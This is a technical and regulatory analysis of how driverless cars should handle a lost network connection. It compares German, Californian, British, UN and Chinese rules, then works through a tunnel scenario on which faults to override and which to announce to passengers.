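A Level 3 car can ask its driver to take over without a network connection, so the network matters little to the rules for such cars. A vehicle with nobody at the wheel depends on people elsewhere, and lawmakers have to decide what it must do when it cannot reach them. German law requires the vehicle to stop. California lets the company choose the response, but requires it to have a backup network and to describe what its vehicles will do if they lose their connection.

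### Germany: a broken link means a stop

Germany opened its roads to driverless vehicles in regular service in July 2021. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move them from trials to regular operation, at first in defined areas. Each vehicle has a technical supervisor, a person who can approve maneuvers or switch off the driving function remotely but does not have to watch the vehicle constantly.

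Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a sufficiently stable radio link that is secured against tampering. If the link breaks or someone accesses it without authorization, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The Act defines that condition more strictly than SAE, which only requires a stable, stopped state. Under the wording that a committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, recommended in 2021, the vehicle must stop at the safest possible place, either on its own or when prompted by the supervisor. A car that brakes in its lane when there is a free parking bay 100 m ahead would probably not meet that definition. The Act therefore allows the vehicle to drive without a link for as long as it needs to reach a suitable place.

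The clause does not specify how long a gap has to last before it counts as a break. At 50 km/h, a vehicle crosses a 300 m stretch without coverage in about 22 seconds. A vehicle that waits five seconds before treating the connection as lost would start looking for a place to stop, while one that waits 30 seconds would drive through. Manufacturers could claim that both designs follow the Act, but the vehicle with the shorter wait would stop far more often.

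Another clause applies to the car at the fallen tree. If a driverless vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line, it must enter a minimal risk condition, suggest possible maneuvers to the supervisor and wait for approval. Without a signal, there would be two separate legal reasons for the car to stay where it is.

The Act is less clear about server failures. The radio still works during one, so a company could argue that the link has not broken, although a link that no longer reaches the supervisor does not serve its purpose. If the supervisor is only busy, the link is intact and the clause does not prevent the vehicle from driving on.

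The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) sets detailed rules on approval and operation. Parliament last amended this ordinance in May 2026. Three months earlier, the German digital industry association Bitkom had objected to a duty to remove a vehicle in a minimal risk condition from the road without delay. Its position paper, *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), called for a workable interpretation in line with the rules for ordinary cars. The objection has some force, because an operator might have to collect its whole fleet at once after a network failure. But a driverless car has no driver to push it aside or wave traffic past, as an ordinary car that breaks down usually does.

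Remotely driven cars without an ADS come under a newer ordinance, which took effect in December 2025 as a five-year trial. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* notes that the ordinance seems to be modeled on the rules for Level 4 vehicles and that it requires a system for minimal risk maneuvers separate from automatic emergency braking. The emergency brake a car already has is therefore not enough. However, the ordinance doesn't specify what the system must be able to do, so a manufacturer might still propose one that only brakes in a straight line.

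### California: a backup network and a written plan

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its revised rules on April 28, 2026. Some took effect immediately and others later, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency response provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

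Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a driverless test vehicle must have a link through which it can seek and receive remote support and report its location and status. The company must certify that it continuously monitors both the vehicle and the link, and that it uses a redundant communications network to do so. It must also describe

- which backups and which capabilities of the ADS are available if the link fails or deteriorates, and
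- how it will deal with a vehicle that has reached a minimal risk condition, for example after a network failure, and which staff will do what.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* repeats these requirements for commercial service. Neither set of rules requires a vehicle to stop when it loses its link. Nuro says its vehicles come to a safe state after a total loss of connectivity, and Zoox says its vehicles can operate without remote staff. Both companies' vehicles could comply if the DMV accepts these descriptions.

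The deployment rules require the vehicle to be able to come to a controlled stop if a failure of the ADS would endanger people. If practicable, the stop must be at a safe distance from the traffic lanes. A lost link is not necessarily such a failure, because the ADS can still drive.

A company can nevertheless commit itself to stopping its vehicles when the link is lost. In its permit application, it has to disclose the vehicles' operating domain and certify that they cannot drive themselves in areas outside it. If the company makes network coverage a condition of that domain, a vehicle that loses its link is outside the domain and has to stop. Otherwise the vehicle may continue, so two cars with identical sensors could behave differently after losing the link in the same place.

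California also requires each company to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case must include the average and maximum latency between the vehicle and the remote assistant, and describe how the company tested that its operations can tolerate those delays. The DMV therefore receives figures on link delays, which a heartbeat timer can fail to detect.

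### Rules that leave the answer to a safety case

Britain relies on the safety case even more heavily. According to *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, the Law Commission recommended that companies that drive cars remotely explain in their safety case how they will reduce the risk after a lost connection. It noted that another vehicle might hit a car that stops in its lane, but left it to the developer to show that its system is safe enough. These recommendations are not law. The Automated Vehicles Act, which received royal assent in May 2024, provides for licensed operators who are responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on trips with nobody in charge on board. Much of the detail depends on regulations that the government plans to have in place in 2027.

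The United Nations has adopted its first general regulation on automated driving systems, but adoption does not make it binding everywhere. One version falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members have six months to object before a new regulation can enter into force. The United States and China belong instead to a 1998 agreement, under which each country still has to turn the common text into national law. The regulation relies largely on the manufacturer's safety case and on an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. A manufacturer would therefore have to justify its design whether the car stops or continues when it loses its link.

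China's draft national standard would require the ADS to handle communication failures on board. This would rule out a design that needs a remote human to bring the car to safety. The draft does not specify whether the car should stop or keep driving.

A safety case can account for differences that a fixed rule doesn't cover, such as the speed of the road or the number of places to park. But it depends on the company thinking of the right scenario, which Waymo had not done before the blackout of December 2025. A regulator who reads a safety case can ask the company to calculate what would happen if every car lost its link or needed an answer during the same hour.

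### What passengers must be able to do

In Germany, passengers can switch off the driving function at any time, and the vehicle must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition. This doesn't require the supervisor's permission, so it can work without a link. The Act also requires the supervisor to contact the passengers as soon as the vehicle is in a minimal risk condition. If the vehicle stopped because it lost its link, the supervisor has to reach them another way, such as by phoning the person who ordered the ride. The call will also fail if the same outage has cut off that person's phone.

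European Union (EU) Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, gives passengers similar means. They must be able to request a minimal risk maneuver and to leave the vehicle once it is stationary. If the safety concept includes a remote operator, they must also be able to call that person from inside the vehicle, which is the only one of these actions that needs a connection.

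California's permit conditions require a vehicle designed for passengers to let them talk with remote staff if a failure endangers anyone or prevents the vehicle from functioning as intended. The earlier deployment rules required this channel only for failures that would endanger passengers or other road users, so a company could have argued that they did not cover a car waiting harmlessly at a dark traffic light. The new wording covers that car, but only while it has a connection. The conditions do not require a button that lets passengers stop the car.

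The revised rules also changed who talks to passengers. The California Code of Regulations previously defined a single remote operator who monitored the vehicle and could communicate with its occupants. The new rules define remote drivers and remote assistants separately and count customer support as another kind of remote support. These separate roles allow Motional to divide the work as it does, with remote assistants who cannot hear the cabin.

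The California Public Utilities Commission may issue further rules for passengers. One of its commissioners proposed the *Track 1A Decision* (2026) on September 4, 2026.

### How quickly a human must answer

Since July 2026, California has required automated vehicle companies to staff a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and answer within 30 seconds. The same limit applies when an official beside the vehicle calls through its two-way voice device. In both cases, the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. During the December 2025 blackout, dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline lasted about five minutes on average.

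The permit conditions set no comparable deadline for a passenger's call or a confirmation request. The company must describe how it decides how many remote assistants to have available at a given time, but the rules set no minimum. During a surge of requests, a company could therefore move staff to the emergency line, meet the 30-second deadline, and leave passengers and cars waiting longer.

Trial guidelines issued by China's transport ministry in December 2023 require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully automated taxis that run without an employee on board. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet of more than 3,000 cars would need at least 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. The jobs may differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a fleet staffed at one to three is much less likely to build up a long queue for remote help. The additional staff still can't reach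 the cars when the link is lost.

California's qualification rules for remote staff also assume a working connection. The state first proposed requiring a permit for all remote staff, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In the final version, only remote drivers need a permit, while remote assistants need a valid driver's license and training for each type of request they answer. Both must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there, which they cannot do without a connection.

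Emergency officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area. The company then has two minutes to send the instruction to its vehicles. The deadline covers only sending, so a company could meet it during a network failure even if no car receives the instruction or moves. According to the DMV, vehicles inside the area must leave and no others may enter. Violations can lead to restrictions on the company's permit, depending on the circumstances, and the DMV would have to decide whether a network failure excuses a violation.

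Firefighters who encounter a disconnected car need a way to move it themselves. Each company must publish instructions that allow them to drive or otherwise remove the vehicle, either on their own or with remote staff. If the vehicle has an override system, it must let police and firefighters immobilize or move the vehicle, and the company must train them to use it. The rules don't require every vehicle to have an override system, so towing may be the only way to move a car that lacks one without remote help.

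### A network failure across a whole city

Suppose every phone network in a city fails for an hour while 300 driverless cars are on the road.

| Rules | What the vehicles would do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act | Each driverless vehicle looks for the safest possible place to stop | How soon it starts looking, and whether there are enough places |
| German remote-driving ordinance | Each remotely driven car performs its minimal risk maneuver | Whether it can do more than brake in its lane |
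| California's DMV rules | Each company's vehicles follow the plan in its permit application | Whether the plans of several companies work together |
| EU and UN approval rules, British law | The response probably depends on the safety case or safety concept | Whether the company considered a failure of this size |
| China's draft standard | The ADS handles the failure on board | Whether it stops or continues |

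A duty to stop protects people from a vehicle that nobody can advise, recall or send help to. But it can also turn a network failure into a traffic jam, as happened on a smaller scale when Cruise's cars stopped in 2022. If all 300 cars brake where they are, nearly all of them block a lane, but if they look for a safe place first and 90% find one, only 30 do.

Now suppose the law lets them continue, and each car has a 5% chance of needing human help during the hour. About 15 get stuck, half as many as under the German rule. Continuing looks better, at least for traffic. But if a power cut has caused the network failure, the traffic signals are dark too, and perhaps half of the cars will need help. Then 150 get stuck, many of them at intersections, and the duty to find a safe place at once does far less damage. (Some cars would have to cross a dark intersection to reach a parking place, so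 the real number under that duty would be higher than 30.)

Therefore, neither a general duty to stop nor a general permission to continue is best in every outage. In this example, the share of cars that can leave the traffic lanes by themselves matters most. The German definition at least addresses this by requiring the car to stop in the safest possible place. California asks companies to describe how they move a vehicle out of the lanes after a dangerous ADS failure, and could ask the same about a lost link.

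Regulators also need to count long stops that end without human help. California requires reports of a "vehicle immobilization", defined as a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. The California DMV adjusted the definition to clarify what counts as human intervention, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. A car that blocks a lane for half an hour and then drives on by itself does not count. Of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo reported for the December blackout, at most 64, or 4%, would have counted. In a city-wide network failure, hundreds of cars could likewise stop and drive on once the signal returns, and very few of those stops would be reported as immobilizations.

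California's SB 1246, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom, deals with large failures more directly. From July 2028, companies must tell local authorities where their vehicles are and what state they are in during a widespread system failure, and must have local technicians to deal with crashes and obstructions (Infobae, *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos*, 2026). The law also requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a US license. Companies face penalties if a vehicle obstructs first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). The Waymo car that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes in December 2025 would have exceeded that limit.

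The duty to report locations will be hardest to meet when the network is down. The company then knows only where each car was when it last sent a message. A car that stops soon afterward is easy to find, but one that drives on for 20 minutes at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 10 km of that position. If the company has given each car a list of stopping places in advance, sharing that list with the city could narrow the search.

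The number of technicians matters as much as their location. Infobae puts Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco Bay Area at about 1,200 cars. If one in ten of them stopped in a traffic lane, there would be 120 cars to move. A crew that needs 15 minutes per car, including the trip, can move two in half an hour, so clearing all 120 within 30 minutes would take

120 ÷ 2 = 60 crews.

The DMV still has to set the response times that companies must meet. If it bases them on a single broken-down car, a company may be able to comply with only a handful of crews, and most of the 120 cars would still be stopped in the road when the half hour ended.

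## Which errors to override and which to show the occupants

Lawmakers have left most decisions about individual errors to the companies, so designers have to decide what the car does about each error and what it shows the occupants.

Suppose a driverless car is carrying two passengers through a one-way road tunnel at 80 km/h. Neither the car nor the passengers' phones have a signal. The end of the tunnel is 4 km ahead, or three minutes away. The next emergency bay, a paved space beside the lanes, is 600 m ahead, or 27 seconds away. It has a phone wired to the tunnel's control room and a door to an escape passage. For any event in the tunnel, the designer can ask five questions:

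- How soon could someone come to harm?
- How sure is the diagnosis?
- Does a passenger know something, or can a passenger do something, that the car cannot?
- Is it possible to undo the action?
- Is stopping here worse than going on?

The table gives the response that seems best for each of six events in this tunnel. Some of these responses would change on a road with a wide shoulder and a good signal.

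| Event | What the car does | What it tells the passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Link loss alone | Overrides the error and drives on | On the screen: no signal for about three minutes |
| Dirty secondary camera | Overrides the error, cleans the lens, and slows down if necessary | Nothing during the ride |
| Loss of backup steering | Slows down, leaves the tunnel and ends the trip at the first good place | Where the trip will end, and that the reason is a technical fault |
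| Uncertainty about a lane closure | Slows down and uses a lane that is clearly open, or parks in the bay | Why it is slowing down; if it parks, where the emergency phone is |
| Smoke from the battery | Heads for the bay, asks the passengers about smoke if only a sensor has detected it, stops and unlocks the doors | To get out, and which way to go |
| Passenger presses stop | Stops in the bay | Immediately: where and when it will stop |

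### Driving on with a fault

Losing the link harms nobody by itself. The tunnel is almost certainly the cause, because the modem has no signal and the car's map shows a tunnel. If the car stopped, it would stay disconnected, whereas driving on should restore the link within three minutes. A car stopped in a tunnel lane could also block an ambulance, as *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reports an automated vehicle did in Austin, Texas. A company that normally stops its cars after a total loss of connection would need to make an exception for tunnels or keep its cars out of them. German law leaves room for such an exception, since it lets the vehicle drive on to the safest possible place, which will usually be outside the tunnel.

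The passengers cannot restore the link, but they may want to know that the SOS button will not reach anyone for three minutes. A line on the screen is enough. The message should change if the modem finds a signal outside the tunnel but the company's server still does not respond.

The dirty camera is a secondary one, so other sensors cover much of the same area. The car can wash the lens or slow down, as Aurora's trucks do. A passenger could wipe the lens by hand, but only by standing in a traffic lane. The car should store the fault and report it to the company when the car reconnects.

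Losing the backup steering is more serious, although the passengers cannot feel it, because the car cannot steer at all if the remaining steering motor fails too. A separate emergency computer would not solve this, because it also needs working steering to follow a path. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), for example, describes a Level 4 design whose emergency stop system, Safe Halt, calculates how to stop from a reference path, a maximum speed along it and a list of obstacles.

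How far the car should drive depends on how likely the second failure is. Suppose a steering motor fails once in 100,000 hours. Leaving the tunnel at 60 km/h takes four minutes, so the chance of a failure on the way is

(4 ÷ 60) ÷ 100,000 ≈ 1 in 1.5 million.

Stopping in the tunnel to avoid such a small risk would make little sense. But whatever destroyed the backup, such as water in a connector, may also threaten the other motor. If that raises the motor's failure rate to one in ten hours, the chance of a failure before the end of the tunnel is 1 in 150. The car should then use the bay, because the chance of a failure on the way there is only about 1 in 1,000. The software therefore needs to diagnose why the backup failed.

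The passengers need to know that the trip will end early, because they will have to find another way to travel. The car cannot guarantee them a replacement until the network connection returns.

### Asking a human, acting alone or parking

In the fourth event, the car detects cones ahead but cannot determine which lane they close. If one lane is clearly open, the car can use it without advice. If either lane might be closed, a car with a working link could send a confirmation request. Asking is worthwhile if the errors it avoids outweigh the cost of waiting:

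(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *C* > *w* × *t*

Here *p*₁ is the chance that the car makes an error by itself, *p*₂ is the chance of an error if it asks a human, *C* is the cost of an error, *w* is the cost of waiting one second, and *t* is the wait in seconds. Suppose the car errs once in 1,000 decisions and the human once in 5,000, an error costs 1,000 units, and each second of waiting costs 0.01 units. Asking then saves

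(1/1,000 − 1/5,000) × 1,000 = 0.8 units,

which pays only for waits of less than 0.8 ÷ 0.01 = 80 seconds. Some real waits are much longer. Axios reports that when some Zoox robotaxis got stuck in an area of Las Vegas that police activity had blocked, solving the problem took about ten minutes even with remote assistants. At 0.01 units a second, ten minutes cost 6 units.

The result changes if the car is unusually likely to be wrong. If it has a 1 in 20 chance of misjudging the cones, asking saves almost 50 units and is worth a wait of up to 83 minutes. If the car makes fewer errors than the human, asking does harm even when the answer is immediate. The ADS therefore needs a good estimate of its chance of error in the current situation, not just its average over all trips.

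When the car loses its link, it cannot get an answer from the company's staff, so asking them avoids no errors, and waiting does more harm the longer it lasts. The signal will not return while the car stands in the tunnel. If the server fails, the car has to wait until the server restarts and cannot estimate when that will be. If the link and the server work but the staff are busy, the company can send an expected waiting time, which the car can use as *t*.

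The passengers are a poor substitute for remote staff in this case. They may not see the cones clearly, they have no training, and a wrong answer could send the car toward road workers.

A car that cannot ask can still park clear of traffic. Suppose it has the 1 in 20 chance of misjudging the closure, so driving on costs 50 units on average. Waiting in a tunnel lane with fast traffic might cost 1 unit a second, or 3,600 units an hour. Waiting in the bay might cost 0.001 units a second, plus 5 units for the delay and the risk of merging again later. An hour in the bay then costs

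5 + (3,600 × 0.001) = 8.6 units.

Parking is by far the best choice. Driving on becomes better only if the car's chance of misjudging the closure is below 8.6 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.9%. Parking also gives the passengers access to the emergency phone, and the control room staff probably know which lane is closed and can contact the company.

### Smoke, and why most alarms are false

A battery fire could harm the passengers very quickly, so the car cannot wait for confirmation that there is one. Driving the remaining 4 km out of the tunnel would keep them in a car that may be burning for three more minutes, so the car should head for the bay. A fire there would endanger other people in the tunnel, so driving out would be better if the exit were only 20 seconds away.

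A smoke alarm may be false, however. Suppose a fault occurs on 1 trip in 10,000. The detector catches 99% of faults, but also gives a false alarm on 0.5% of the trips without one. In a million trips there are 100 faults, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also produces about 5,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is

99 ÷ (99 + 5,000) ≈ 2%.

The detector gives false alarms on few trips, but real faults are much rarer, so most of its alarms are false. To make half of all alarms true, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about a fiftieth of its current level, or 1 trip in 10,000.

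A 2% chance of a battery fire is a good reason to head for the bay, since the car can merge back into traffic if the alarm proves false, but a weaker reason to send two people into an escape passage on foot. During the 27 seconds before it reaches the bay, the car can ask them whether they see or smell smoke. Suppose people notice smoke in 90% of real fires and mistakenly report it in 1% of false alarms. The chance of a fire then rises from 2% to about 64% if they report smoke and falls to about 0.2% if they don't.

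Passengers can answer this question better than the car can, but a battery can overheat before it smokes. Even if they say no, the car should stay in the bay until it has checked the battery's temperature. If nobody answers, it should treat the alarm as real. Fumes from another vehicle could also set off the detector and mislead the passengers, so a temperature reading is a better second check than another smoke detector.

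### How aircraft cockpits rank and suppress alerts

Aircraft designers also have to decide which faults deserve the crew's attention. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification rule for large airplanes, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), divides alerts into three levels according to how quickly the crew must notice them and respond. The last column of the table applies the same levels to the tunnel.

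| Level | What the crew must do | Color | Comparable message in the tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice immediately and respond immediately | Red | Smoke: get out |
| Caution | Notice immediately and respond afterward | Amber or yellow | The car is about to park: stay seated until it stops |
| Advisory | Be aware, and possibly respond later | Any color except red or green | No signal for three minutes |

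Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example a light and a sound. In a robotaxi, this would also help passengers who cannot see the screen or hear spoken messages.

Many faults need no alert. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a guide to meeting the rule, advises against alerts for conditions that the crew does not need to know about. In its example, which is similar to the dirty camera, the pilots may not need to know that one sensor has failed in a system that has several.

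The guide distinguishes between inhibiting an alert, which prevents it from appearing, and suppressing one that has already appeared. It recommends inhibiting an alert that would dangerously distract the crew, that is unnecessary, or that the system can combine with others into one. In the tunnel car, a broken power cable might disable both the backup steering and a camera, but the passengers need only one message about where the trip will end.

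Spoken alerts should normally play one at a time, but a more urgent alert should interrupt a less urgent one if a delay would matter. The instruction to get out should therefore interrupt any message about the missing signal.

Pilots must be able to silence an alert if it was caused by a failure in the alerting system and interferes with safe flying. The control must not be so easy to reach that they use it by accident or reflex, and the cockpit must show clearly that the alert is silenced. A passenger who mutes the car's voice should see a similar notice, and muting should not block a later instruction to get out.

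Frequent false alerts add to pilots' workload and weaken their trust, so they may ignore a real one. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports that some pilots switch off their terrain warning system's spoken alerts because they become a nuisance at low altitude. The FAA warned that this can end with an airplane flying into the ground.

Pilots also have training and checklists, so an alert can direct them to the right procedure. A passenger may be in a driverless car for the first time, so the alert itself has to include the instruction.

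### What passengers want to hear

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested how much a driverless car should announce. In the study, 41 people aged 19 to 30 took virtual-reality rides, watching the road during some parts and using a phone during others. In one version, the car announced all six planned events immediately. In a selective version, it announced an emergency vehicle immediately but waited 20 seconds before reporting a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival time. It did not mention a pedestrian crossing, a work zone or a mild slowdown.

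On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the selective version as less interruptive (2.1 against 3.7) and more appropriate (5.1 against 4.5), but less useful (3.7 against 4.5), mainly because they missed the messages the car left out. Delaying a message by 20 seconds did not significantly reduce its usefulness, so the car can finish a lane change before it explains where the trip will end. However, none of the six events was a fault in the car, and people may be less patient about faults.

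Average trust was the same in both versions, but people who already trusted automated cars liked the selective version much more than people who did not. One participant complained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". A sighted participant in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026) had the same worry about a car that made no sound when a pedestrian appeared. A blind participant wanted much more information, including the current speed and how much of the trip was complete.

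The closest evidence on faults comes from *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), in which 39 people each took three simulated rides of about four minutes. The car drove correctly every time, and a voice explained what it was doing. On one ride the explanations were vague, using "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a van. On the other two they were specific and exposed recognition errors, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist. Passengers could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

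| Explanations | Anxiety (1–7) | Feeling of safety (1–7) | Wish to take control (1–7) | Average button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.8 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 2.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

Hearing about many harmless errors made people more anxious. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations also made people feel less safe, but the difference from the ride with one error was tiny and not significant. The study doesn't show that the anxiety was unreasonable. If a car misidentifies half the things it describes, its passengers have good reason to worry, even if it drives correctly for four minutes.

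An explanation can also help after the event. In *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities*, Schneider (2025) showed 40 people a recorded ride in an automated vehicle and gave half of them live explanations. Those who got explanations rated their feeling of control at 3.7 out of 7, against 2.7 for the others, but did not feel significantly safer. When the others later received explanations on a phone, their rating rose to 3.4. In another experiment, Schneider found that explanations have limits when a failure is not critical. If a steering fault ends the trip, a passenger may need another car more than an explanation.

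Explanations seem most useful when the car acts abruptly. In the field study *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), an in-car display increased passengers' confidence when the car braked hard at a crosswalk, but had no significant effect when it braked gently.

Telling people about a risk beforehand may also soften their reaction to errors. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), errors increased perceived risk less among people given a high-risk description of the car than among people given no risk information. That difference could be due to chance, so it only weakly supports announcing the loss of signal before the car enters the tunnel.

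### Telling passengers everything, or only what they can use

Passengers disagree about how much they want to know. In a workshop held before the online experiment in *Information vs situation* (2025), people designed a car's display. Some wanted the car to communicate explicitly only in an emergency. Others wanted to be able to see at any moment how it interpreted the road and chose its actions, and considered this crucial for trusting it.

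The case for telling passengers everything is that they bear the risk, and a designer cannot know in advance what information they could use. Someone with asthma may want to get out at the first hint of smoke, and someone else may decide never to ride with the company again. Companies also have an interest in hiding faults. In the Oxford experiment by Omeiza's team, vague explanations kept passengers as calm as accurate ones did, so a company could use vague explanations to make a poor system seem reliable.

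One reason to tell occupants only what they can use is the risk of false alarms. If 98% of alerts about a fault are false and the car announces them all, passengers will learn to ignore them. A true alert can also do harm if it gives frightened people nothing to do. For example, two passengers who hear that the backup steering has failed might demand to get out in the traffic lane. *Information vs situation* cites an experiment by Koo and colleagues with people in the driver's seat, in which explaining both what the car was doing and why led to the safest driving but also increased negative feelings. Passengers without controls would have that discomfort without the benefit of safer driving.

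The second case is stronger for messages that interrupt the ride, and the first is stronger for information that passengers can look up. The car can use speech only for instructions and changes to the trip, and keep a full list of faults on the screen for anyone who opens it. The list works without a connection, and the company can send a copy after the ride. Blind passengers need a spoken version on request. Participants in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision passengers, preferred information on demand because it avoids overload.

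The car should announce a fault, not just list it, if the fault would make a reasonable passenger want to get out at the next safe place. It should therefore announce the lost backup steering, even though nobody on board can repair it, but it need not announce the dirty camera.

### When to delay a passenger's stop request

A passenger who presses stop may know something the car does not, for example that the other passenger is ill. In a tunnel, though, stopping immediately could lead to a rear-end collision and leave both of them beside fast traffic. Suppose 1 request in 50 concerns an urgent danger, in which each second of delay costs 1 unit. Driving 27 seconds to the bay then costs

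27 ÷ 50 = 0.54 units

on average. If standing in the lane also costs 1 unit a second, stopping there for a minute while the passengers get out costs 60 units. The car should delay the stop until it reaches the bay.

A delay is also justified if the car is halfway through a lane change or in the middle of an intersection, but not merely because the company prefers to complete the trip.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends that high-risk AI applications have a stop function that takes priority over all others and stays active until someone explicitly resets it. It also warns that sudden shutdowns can create risks. A car can address both points by giving up its destination as soon as someone presses the stop button, while still choosing a safe place to stop. It should continue only after the passengers confirm that they want to. If only one of the two passengers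 wants to stop, the car should still do so, because a short stop in the bay is only a minor inconvenience to the other.

The car needs to acknowledge the request immediately, or the passenger may think the button is broken. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical first ride in a Level 4 car, which swerves on a highway because of a brake malfunction. The ADS denies the person's request while it completes the maneuver, and reports only that it is trying to correct a malfunction. The refusal may be right, but the message omits what will happen next. In the tunnel, the car could slow down slightly and show "Stopping in the emergency bay in 25 seconds", with a countdown.

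Some dangers call for a shorter delay. If passengers see floodwater or a person on the road ahead that the car has not detected, it should brake immediately, as hard as the traffic behind allows, because an unnecessary stop is easier to recover from than a collision. The car cannot distinguish an emergency from an ordinary request if passengers press the same button for both, so designers could add a second action, such as holding the button down, that means "brake now". However, a frightened passenger might use it without good reason.

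If a passenger is ill, driving on may be best, because the car would be back in phone coverage in three minutes. The car could offer both the bay and the end of the tunnel on its screen, with the time to each, and stop in the bay if nobody chooses.

Passengers have little time to learn these controls in an emergency. Robotaxi users in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) suggested teaching people about emergency controls while they wait for the car.

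Once the car has stopped in the bay, it should unlock the doors and announce which side is safe, but let the passengers open them. A blind participant in the study on dignity warned that automatic doors could be really dangerous.
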